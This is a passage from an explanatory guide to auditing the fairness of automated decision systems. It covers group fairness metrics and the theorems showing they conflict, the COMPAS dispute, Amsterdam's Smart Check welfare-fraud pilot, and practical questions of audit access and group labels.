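When the decision is a burden, such as a fraud investigation, innocent people have the strongest complaint. *Ŷ* = 1 now means that the system flags someone, and *Y* = 1 that the person did commit fraud. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, and the fairness metric requires it to be equal:

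Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = A) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = B)

The news organisation ProPublica used this comparison to criticise COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Grazioso and colleagues recount ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The metric doesn't count guilty people whom the system misses, so a system could wrongly flag innocent people at the same rate in both groups while catching offenders in only one.

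In hiring, the same formula counts unqualified people who are selected, which mainly harms whoever loses a place to them. Before interpreting the figure, the auditor therefore has to establish whether a "positive" decision is good or bad for the person.

*Equalised odds* requires both rates to match:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

Equalised odds is probably the metric closest to the claim that a system "works equally well for all", and the tool in the example satisfies it. Equal overall accuracy would be weaker evidence, because a tool can be equally accurate for two groups while wrongly refusing people in one and wrongly accepting people in the other. In the lending study, equalised odds reduced profit to 80.2 per cent of the maximum, because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group that was hardest to predict.

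A system with equal error rates across groups may still harm one group more than another. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) points out that metrics of this kind assume a positive decision is equally good or bad for people regardless of their actual outcome. But a loan helps a borrower who can repay it and may ruin one who can't.

### A score that means different things

A recruiter who interviews the people whom the tool selected will notice something that the error rates do not show. Of those from group A, 80 per cent are qualified, against 63 per cent of those from group B. *Predictive parity* requires this share, the precision, to be equal:

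Pr(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = A) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = B)

The gap arises because group B has more unqualified applicants, so the same error rate lets more of them through. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool generally can't equalise both its error rates and its precision. The recruiter may come to distrust everyone from group B, including the 240 who are qualified. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that precision is usually called the hit rate in predictive policing. If searches of one group turn up evidence less often, the police may be searching its members on weaker grounds.

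Precision is easy to confuse with the true positive rate because their formulas, written as conditional probabilities, contain the same two terms in opposite order. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, an article on fairness metrics and EU law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell label the formula for the true positive rate "predictive parity", which is the name for equal precision across groups.

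For a system that gives each person a score *R* between 0 and 1, the corresponding metric is *calibration* by group:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = A) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = B) = *r*

If a score is calibrated, 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 turn out to be qualified in each group. If the share is 70 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other, a recruiter who treats equal scores equally will misjudge candidates from at least one group. Weerts and colleagues note that calibration has more to do with what users believe about people than with who gets the benefits.

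A calibrated score can still be useless to a whole group. Suppose the tool has so little information about group B that it gives every member a score of 0.3. Since 30 per cent of them are qualified, the score is perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.5, the employer would refuse all 300 qualified people. Calibration is also weak evidence that a developer tried to be fair. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites earlier work which found that ordinary training produces calibration without any fairness constraint.

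### When the record is wrong

Every metric that uses *Y* depends on the record of who was qualified. Suppose the record comes from supervisors who underrated 200 qualified members of group B, so that it shows 300 qualified people in the group when there were 500. If the tool selects these 200 at the same 20% rate as others rated unqualified, it selects 40 of them. Added to the 240 it selects from the recorded 300, that makes 280 of the 500, a true positive rate of 0.56 against 0.80 in group A. The audit would still report 0.80 for both groups, because it counts only the people the supervisors rated qualified.

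Amazon built a recruitment tool that had this weakness, though the company has said it never used it. The tool penalised signs that an applicant was a woman, such as membership of a women's chess team. Weerts and colleagues observe that it was not necessarily less accurate for women than for men. It had learned from hiring decisions made when Amazon hired mainly men for technical jobs, and copying those decisions would have improved its score on any test that used them as the correct answers.

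The people a system refuses usually have no recorded outcome, so Wachter and colleagues conclude that a randomised trial would often be the only way to learn whether a system in use satisfies an error-based metric. Precision is easier to check because it requires outcomes only for the people selected.

Wachter and colleagues sort fairness metrics by their dependence on recorded outcomes. A metric is *bias-preserving* if a perfect predictor, one that reproduces the recorded outcomes exactly, always satisfies it. The rest are *bias-transforming*, and using them requires someone to decide which differences between groups the system should show. Of 20 metrics in a 2018 review, Wachter and colleagues count 13 as bias-preserving, including equal opportunity, equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected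 characteristic. Demographic parity and conditional demographic parity are bias-transforming.

The two-group example illustrates this concern. A perfect predictor would select 500 people from group A and 300 from group B. It would satisfy every error-based metric, but the impact ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.60. Improving the tool's accuracy would therefore widen the gap in selection rates, whether the records reflect real differences in qualification or the supervisors' prejudice. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as avoid adding to it, so they recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people.

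Hardt and colleagues see the same property as a merit. Where repayment rates actually differ between groups, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor of repayment, and they think such a predictor can hardly count as discriminatory. Wachter and colleagues partly agree, accepting that blindly enforcing demographic parity in lending could put more members of a disadvantaged group into bankruptcy.

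The classification also gives too much weight to the metric and too little to the data. Equal opportunity preserves a recruiter's prejudice if *Y* records whom the recruiter hired. If *Y* records whether a biopsy found cancer, it reflects much less prejudice, and equal opportunity protects patients from missed diagnoses.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) traces such disagreements to two worldviews. Under the first, "what you see is what you get", the data measure people accurately. Under the second, "we're all equal", a recorded difference between groups is a measurement error. The example's figures are compatible with both. Before using an error-based metric, an auditor should find out who recorded the outcome and whether the organisation would be content with a tool that reproduced that record perfectly.

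### Like cases treated unlike

Even with perfect records, group statistics reveal little about how a system reached its decisions. Hardt and colleagues imagine two scores. One combines an applicant's financial activity with a close proxy for race, such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which correlates with race but also directly affects repayment. Most people would find the first score more objectionable, but the combined statistics of race, score and repayment can be identical for both, so no test that uses only those three can distinguish the scores.

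Opposite biases can also cancel out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, leaving equal selection rates. The paper proposes a test that calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first one treats the groups differently.

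*Individual fairness*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, does away with groups and requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different two people are for the task, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different. *M*(*x*) gives person *x*'s probability of each outcome, and *D* is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. If two call-centre applicants differ by 0.02, their chances of reaching the recruiter may differ by at most two percentage points. A strict pass mark breaks this rule because it gives opposite results to people who barely differ. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow the system to decide partly by chance.

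Someone has to supply the measure of similarity, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their approach. They expect a regulator or civil rights organisation to propose one, and want it to be public. Ferrer and colleagues warn that experts may build their own biases into it. If the employer measures similarity by diplomas, older applicants without one count as different from younger applicants who have one, and the tool may treat the two very differently. The metric barely constrains how the tool treats such pairs, because it compares only similar people, a limit that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) observes that applying a rule consistently does not justify it. An employer that rejects everyone with a long commute treats like cases alike, even if the rule is pointless.

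*Counterfactual fairness* compares each person with an imagined version of the same person in another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would be the same in both worlds. For someone in group A whose other characteristics are *x*, this means:

Pr(*Ŷ* with *G* set to A | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = Pr(*Ŷ* with *G* set to B | *X* = *x*, *G* = A)

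To set a person's group to B, the auditor must change the label and also work out what else about the person would have been different. This requires a causal diagram of how group membership affects everything else about them.

A simpler test changes only the protected attribute in a person's record, such as age. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how people choose fairness metrics, uses the name "counterfactual fairness" for this test, which can give a different result from the causal one. Suppose the call centre's tool rejects a qualified 50-year-old because he lacks the recent diploma. Changing only his date of birth doesn't change the decision, so the tool passes the simpler test. But if he had actually been 25, he would probably have taken the diploma and been accepted, so the tool fails the causal test.

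The causal version depends on an accurate causal diagram. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that somebody must first choose which imagined worlds count. For race, the comparison might be with the same person under a different name, or with different schools, neighbours and grandparents. Researchers also dispute how much the method adds. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) equates it with demographic parity, a much simpler group metric. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), rejects that claim.

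### Harm to a combination of groups

A tool can treat women and men equally, and young and old equally, while treating young women badly. Suppose it selects the following numbers of applicants:

| | Under 40 | 40 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Women | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The selection rate is 40 per cent for men, for women and for each age group, so the tool satisfies demographic parity for both sex and age. Yet young women and older men have a third of the chance that the other applicants have. Kearns and colleagues named this problem *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix a result. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), they extend both demographic parity and equal false positive rates to every subgroup *S* that combinations of protected characteristics can define. For demographic parity, the rule is:

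Pr(*S*) × |Pr(*Ŷ* = 1) − Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *S*)| ≤ *γ*

The first term is the subgroup's share of all applicants, the second is the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and *γ* is the tolerance. For young women, the product is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05.

Multiplying by the subgroup's share stops the auditor from flagging a handful of people whose results may be due to chance, but it also hides serious harm to small minorities. If the tool refused every member of a subgroup that made up 1 per cent of applicants, the result would be 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, which a tolerance of 0.01 would allow.

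The number of subgroups is another difficulty, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 full combinations. Finding the worst-treated subgroup can be computationally very hard in principle, though *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that standard machine-learning shortcuts make it manageable. The paper also describes experiments from 2019 in which models repaired with common methods often satisfied the fairness rule for each characteristic separately but substantially violated it for combinations.

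### Harms that no group metric measures

All these metrics compare decisions, scores or errors. They measure *allocative* harms, which concern who gets what. People can also be harmed by how a system portrays or addresses them (*representational* harms), or by being refused without an explanation.

Dwork and colleagues give an example of demeaning treatment. A lender shows an advertisement for a loan on poor terms to people with low credit scores, who include most members of a minority. If the lender wanted to drive the minority away, it could replace the advertisement with a hostile message. It would still be treating people with similar credit scores alike, and a metric that counts who saw which advertisement would give the same result.

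Stereotyped depiction is just as easy to miss. Wachter and colleagues cite research on recommendation letters, which often describe men as "brilliant" and women as "hard-working". If the call centre's tool summarised applicants in the same way, women and men might still reach the recruiter at identical rates. An auditor could count the adjectives, but would first have to decide, without help from any fairness metric, which ones belittle people.

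In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration falsely accused parents of fraud. Weerts and colleagues recount that parents who asked for their files received pages of redacted text. People cannot challenge a decision without an explanation, even if the system's error rates are the same for every group. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation clear enough for them to contest an automated decision, as Grazioso and colleagues note. To find such harms, an auditor has to read the system's messages and refusal letters and talk to the people who received them.

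### From a promise to a metric

A single system may need several metrics. In *I think this is fair*, 26 participants matched metrics with personal characteristics, and only six made the same choice for every characteristic. An organisation may likewise understand fairness differently for age than for race, so the auditor should ask about each characteristic separately.

| Promise | Harm if the organisation breaks it | Metric | Blind spot |
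|---|---|---|---|
| "Every group has the same chance" | A group is shut out of an opportunity | Selection rates, demographic parity | Which members of the group the system selects |
| "An equal chance for every qualified applicant" | The system refuses qualified people | True positive rate, equal opportunity | Mistakes in the record of who is qualified |
| "Honest people have nothing to fear" | The system burdens innocent people | False positive rate | Guilty people who escape notice, and mistakes in the record of guilt |
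| "Works equally well for all" | One group suffers more errors of either kind | Equalised odds | How much each error hurts, and mistakes in the record |
| "A score means the same for everyone" | Users misjudge people in one group | Calibration, predictive parity | Qualified people with low scores because the system knows little about them |
| "We treat like cases alike" | Similar people get different results | Individual fairness | Bias in the measure of similarity |
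| "Your background makes no difference" | A person would have done better in another group | Counterfactual fairness | Mistakes in the causal diagram |
| "Fair to people of every background" | A combination of groups does badly | Subgroup metrics | Very small subgroups |
| "We treat everyone with respect" | Demeaning messages, stereotypes, unexplained refusals | None: read the messages and interview the people affected | Harm that nobody reports or recognises |

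## When fairness metrics conflict, and what a stated value can settle

An employer that promises both "an equal chance for every applicant, qualified or not" and "a score that means the same for everyone" usually cannot keep both promises with any screening tool. The two-group tool described above has the same error rates in both groups, yet 80 per cent of those it selects from group A are qualified, compared with 63 per cent of those it selects from group B. The employer could make those percentages equal only by making the error rates unequal. This conflict does not result from how the tool was built.

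### The arithmetic of the conflict

Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no tool treats a group: the base rate *p*, the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), and the precision (PPV, for "positive predictive value").

In a group of *N* people, *pN* are qualified, and the tool selects TPR × *pN* of them. Among the people it selects, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified people for each qualified one. Multiplying these two figures gives the number of unqualified people selected, and dividing that by all (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people gives the false positive rate:

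FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the employer wants both precision and the true positive rate to be 0.8 in each group. In group A, where *p* is 0.5, the false positive rate must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In group B, where *p* is 0.3, it must be 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.086. The tool would have to select only 60 of group B's 700 unqualified applicants instead of 140, while still selecting 100 of group A's 500.

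Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to prove a general result. If base rates differ and a tool has the same precision in both groups, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. (The false negative rate is 1 − TPR, the share of qualified people the tool misses.)

An exception occurs when precision is 1, because the middle term is then zero and so is every false positive rate. The call centre's tool is an example, since everyone it forwards is qualified and it forwards the same share of qualified people in each age group. Its precision and both error rates therefore match across age groups, although the base rates differ. The tool still misses 160 qualified applicants, so the exception does not require perfect prediction, though people often describe it that way.

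Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for tools that give each person a probability. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** each score matches the true frequency of the outcome in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
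- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. If *y* is the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of people without it, then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to:

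*p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*)

The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so *p* must be the same too. The only exception is when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the fraction on the right is undefined and the tool predicts perfectly. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to human judgement as well as software.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. An auditor therefore needs to know how large the conflict is in a given case. If 45 per cent of group B were qualified instead of 30, holding precision and the true positive rate at 80 per cent would require a false positive rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in group A. Many organisations would tolerate that difference. Better prediction also reduces the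 conflict. If the tool selected 90 per cent of the qualified and 10 per cent of the unqualified in both groups, precision would be 90 per cent in group A and 79 per cent in group B, instead of 80 and 63.

### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of the public argument over ProPublica's claim that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was biased against black people. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared defendants' scores with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a higher-risk rating to about 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white ones as low risk.

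Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong metric and pointed instead to predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for black and white defendants. Other critics of ProPublica found that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica had itself reported that the predictions were right at similar rates, 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white ones.

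Both sides had calculated correctly. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Putting these base rates and ProPublica's error rates into the identity gives a precision of 0.63 for black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, a tool of this accuracy could have satisfied Northpointe's metric or ProPublica's, but not both. Chouldechova found that the error rates were also unequal at the cut-off preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica had set the threshold for "higher risk" too low.

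*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake in the data that had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the figures for precision but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The records also show only arrests, so neither side could measure actual reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest black people who reoffend than white people who do, the difference in base rates is partly due to policing.

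Chouldechova also used ProPublica's figures to calculate how unequal error rates could affect sentences. If a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a high-risk rating, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 extra months, and their white counterparts 2.8. The same error rates would be much less troubling if a high-risk rating brought support instead of punishment.

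### Does fairness require any of these metrics?

Anyone who thinks that fairness requires every one of these metrics must conclude that fair prediction is usually impossible. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues instead that fairness never required most of them. The argument has three premises:

1. If fairness requires a metric, every perfectly fair algorithm satisfies it.
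2. A certain algorithm for predicting coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm can violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria in the literature, all except calibration within groups.

In the example, each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room. Suppose the coins land in exact proportion to their labels:

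| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| False negative rate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The base rates are equal here, so the incompatibility theorems do not explain the gaps. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there all have close to a 50% chance of heads, which makes their flips harder to predict.

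The first premise follows from what "requires" means and the third is arithmetic, so critics have to reject the second or deny that the coin example is relevant to people. One objection is that a prediction with no consequences can't be unfair to anybody. Hedden answers that even if we attached prizes to the predictions, nobody would fare worse because of their room.

A more serious objection is that rooms are nothing like races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there does not affect how their coins land. Hedden accepts this but thinks that one counterexample is enough. The argument also works with real people. Suppose we use a calibrated algorithm to predict loan defaults and randomly assign the borrowers to two rooms. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm has not wronged anyone because of their room.

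*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by four researchers, who hold that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a defendant's risk score depends on how other people with similar records behaved. A metric might therefore be necessary for predictions about people even if it is unnecessary for coins. Hedden's example of borrowers makes this reply harder to defend, because their scores could also come from other people's records. A critic could still say that equal error rates become necessary when the groups have a history of unequal treatment. The critic would need to explain why that history makes equal error rates a requirement, when it might only make unequal rates better evidence of unfairness.

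Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, treats error rates as evidence of this kind. Her measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. She starts from the fact that anyone who acts on an uncertain prediction has to weigh these two errors against each other. The jurist Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, while airport security staff accept many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist. A court would obviously discriminate if it required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a probability of guilt to convict black ones. Hellman argues that weighing the two errors differently for each race would be the same wrong. With COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white ones.

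But an unequal ratio does not prove that anyone used unequal standards, as Hellman acknowledges. The ratio also depends on who is being judged. If the police arrested 100 people at random, a court would release far more of them than if the police had arrested only strong suspects, even with the same standard of proof. An agency that flags 40 of 100 innocent people in a group could exploit this by screening another 100 who are obviously innocent and clearing them all. That would halve the group's false positive rate without helping any of the original 40. Sharad Goel argues, in a talk abstract quoted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

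Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate whether the data exaggerate a group's base rate, as arrest records may, and whether a real difference in base rates comes from an earlier injustice. If people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against a prisoner may be predicting accurately, but it makes the victim of one wrong suffer again, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

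The legal scholar Aziz Huq would also count a tool's effects on members of a minority whom it never scores, such as people it protects from crime. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that often gives well-prepared men low grades. Those low grades may help less-skilled men who compete with them for jobs, but that does not make the exam fair to the men who took it.

Hedden and Hellman disagree less about error rates than they first appear to. Hedden's fair algorithm for predicting coin flips also fails Hellman's measure, since the ratio of false positives to false negatives is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. But Hellman never claimed that fairness requires equal ratios, and Hedden allows that a failed metric may be some evidence of unfairness.

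They differ more over whether a score must mean the same thing for everyone. Hedden thinks fairness probably requires this, because otherwise people with equal scores have different chances of the outcome depending on their group. Hellman thinks this kind of accuracy mainly bears on what a decision-maker should believe, while fairness concerns what the decision-maker does. If an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, we need to know whether the errors raise or lower men's grades before we can say who has a complaint. This is a good reason not to treat unequal precision as unfair in itself. But belief and action are hard to separate in practice. A recruiter who learns that 37 per cent of the people selected from group B are unqualified may start rejecting the qualified 63 per cent as well.

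Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. This principle helps to trace the disagreement to the choice of those features. If being qualified is what justifies getting a job, qualified people in both groups should have equal chances, and a gap in true positive rates is unfair. If what counts is the evidence available at the time, people with the same evidence should have equal chances, and the coin algorithm passes. An organisation cannot use statistics to determine which features justify an unequal outcome, but it can state its position before it builds anything.

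### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam did this more carefully than most. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a needless investigation is a burden on the applicant. The city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also expected the model to find problem applications better than staff did and to subject fewer people to unnecessary checks.

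The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint account, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes a model that used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

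Officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so they chose to equalise the false positive *share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this metric with three others for the original model. "Innocent" here means that the application did not warrant investigation.

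| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of innocent people (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| People wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged (1 − precision) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

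The disparity looks smaller on the city's metric than on the false positive rate. Among all applicants, non-Dutch people were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, but among innocent applicants they were 70 per cent more likely. The figures imply that 47 per cent of Dutch applications and 60 per cent of non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. At those base rates, even if the same share of each group's applications were wrongly flagged, innocent non-Dutch applicants would still be about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than innocent Dutch ones. The two metrics would give nearly the same result if very few applications in either group warranted investigation.

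The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This largely worked on the city's own metric. The original model had wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and the new model wrongly flagged both groups at about the same rate.

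Other gaps widened. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. The theorems rule out equality on all the metrics at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorems when it calls the conflict between metrics mathematically guaranteed.

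In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people for investigation than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher cut-off could have reduced investigations, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

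The pilot clearly broke the promise of fewer needless checks. The promise of more equal treatment than before is harder to judge. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it to. An earlier test found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that did badly in the pilot.

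Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, although its project manager conceded that the city could not be sure the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said that continuing with such a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers. It had measured their biases but had not corrected them.

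### What the promise decides

A stated value can settle whose complaint takes priority. The original promise of "an equal chance for every qualified applicant" puts qualified people who miss out first, so the employer in the two-group example must keep the true positive rates equal. With both rates at 0.8, the employer can still choose between equal false positive rates and equal precision. Equal false positive rates give the recruiter a less reliable list from group B than from group A. Equal precision gives unqualified people in group B a smaller chance of being selected than unqualified people in group A. Neither choice breaks the promise, because the employer promised nothing to recruiters or unqualified applicants.

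A more detailed statement can settle more. A city could say how many innocent people it is willing to investigate to find one serious error, which groups it will compare, and whether it aims to equalise wrongful flags among all applicants or only among innocent ones. Amsterdam chose deliberately on the last point, but it corrected only for nationality, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

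Before collecting any data, the auditor should also check whether an organisation's promises are compatible. "Works equally well for all" and "a score means the same for everyone" will usually conflict when base rates differ. "We do not use race" can also conflict with a promise of calibrated scores. In a variation on the coin example, Hedden removes the labels and supposes that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. Calibrated scores are then possible only if they use the room. If an organisation has made two promises that it can't keep together, it will break one whether or not it chooses which, so the auditor should ask which one it will give up and record the answer.

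Stating a value does not make a base rate accurate, and choosing a fairness metric does not settle whether to use the system at all. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, which persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. The council still wanted the experiment to end. It thought that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. Equalising the rates of wrongful investigation across groups would not have addressed that objection.

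## Gathering the data and running the test

An employer that has agreed on what its promise means still has to let an auditor check whether it keeps that promise. The auditor makes choices about access, group labels, comparisons and statistical tests. A poor choice about any of these can make a biased tool look fair or a fair one look biased.

### How much the auditor can see

An auditor needs at least a log of past decisions. Adding group labels to the log lets the auditor compare selection rates, but not determine whether the tool would have treated the same applicant differently under another name. For that, the auditor has to send the tool invented or altered applications. An auditor who also has the training data and the model can trace a gap in selection rates to a particular input or to skewed records.

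Companies often refuse that much access. DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper by four UK regulators, reports that organisations are reluctant to cooperate, that clients supply inconsistent documents, and that outside researchers risk legal sanctions for collecting data from websites.

The value of seeing inside a model depends on the audit question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers whose average predictions differed between two groups by varying amounts. Simulated auditors estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries. Some saw only the model's outputs, while others saw varying amounts of its internal layers. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to those layers. In a separate experiment, access to the internals was decisive in catching a dishonest developer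 who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input.

These classifiers used five inputs and synthetic data, so the balance may differ for a real hiring tool. Still, an auditor of the call centre could reasonably trade access to the model's internals for many more queries, provided there is some other check on honesty, such as resubmitting logged applications and comparing the answers with the decisions that real applicants received.

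Some tools return a score as well as a decision. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) found that scores can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to compare selection rates, but help little when the gap is close to the tolerance. The paper also warns that average scores are only a substitute for decisions. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in group B scores 0.5. The averages are equal, but with a cut-off of 0.6 the tool selects half of group A and nobody from group B.

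The auditor should also record which version of the tool produced each decision. Developers retrain some models weekly or daily, and the DRCF paper points out that earlier results may not hold afterwards.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Employers often don't know their applicants' ethnicity, religion or disabilities. Chien and colleagues list this missing information among the five main problems that US investigations of algorithms raise for researchers. An auditor can ask people for the information, guess it, or arrange for someone else to hold it.

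Asking people which group they belong to gives the most accurate label for each person who answers, but those who answer may not be representative. In the earlier example, a tool selects 50 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B, with 1,000 applicants in each. Suppose that 80 per cent of the selected people in group B disclose their group, but only 40 per cent of the rejected people do. Among those who disclose, the tool selected 304 of 552, or 55 per cent. If disclosure in group A doesn't depend on the result, group A's selection rate stays at 50 per cent, and group B appears to be favoured. The employer can partly check for this because it knows everyone's result. If the selection rate is higher among people who disclosed than among all applicants, the result probably influenced who answered.

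Guessing usually means combining census figures on surnames with the make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. This covers everybody, but it mislabels some people, and random mistakes make the groups look more alike than they are. If the method puts 20 per cent of each group in the other one, the measured selection rates become 47.6 and 40.4 per cent, and the impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. Mistakes that aren't random can exaggerate a gap. A method that identifies members of a minority mainly when they live in poor, segregated districts will miss the better-off members, whom employers may select more often.

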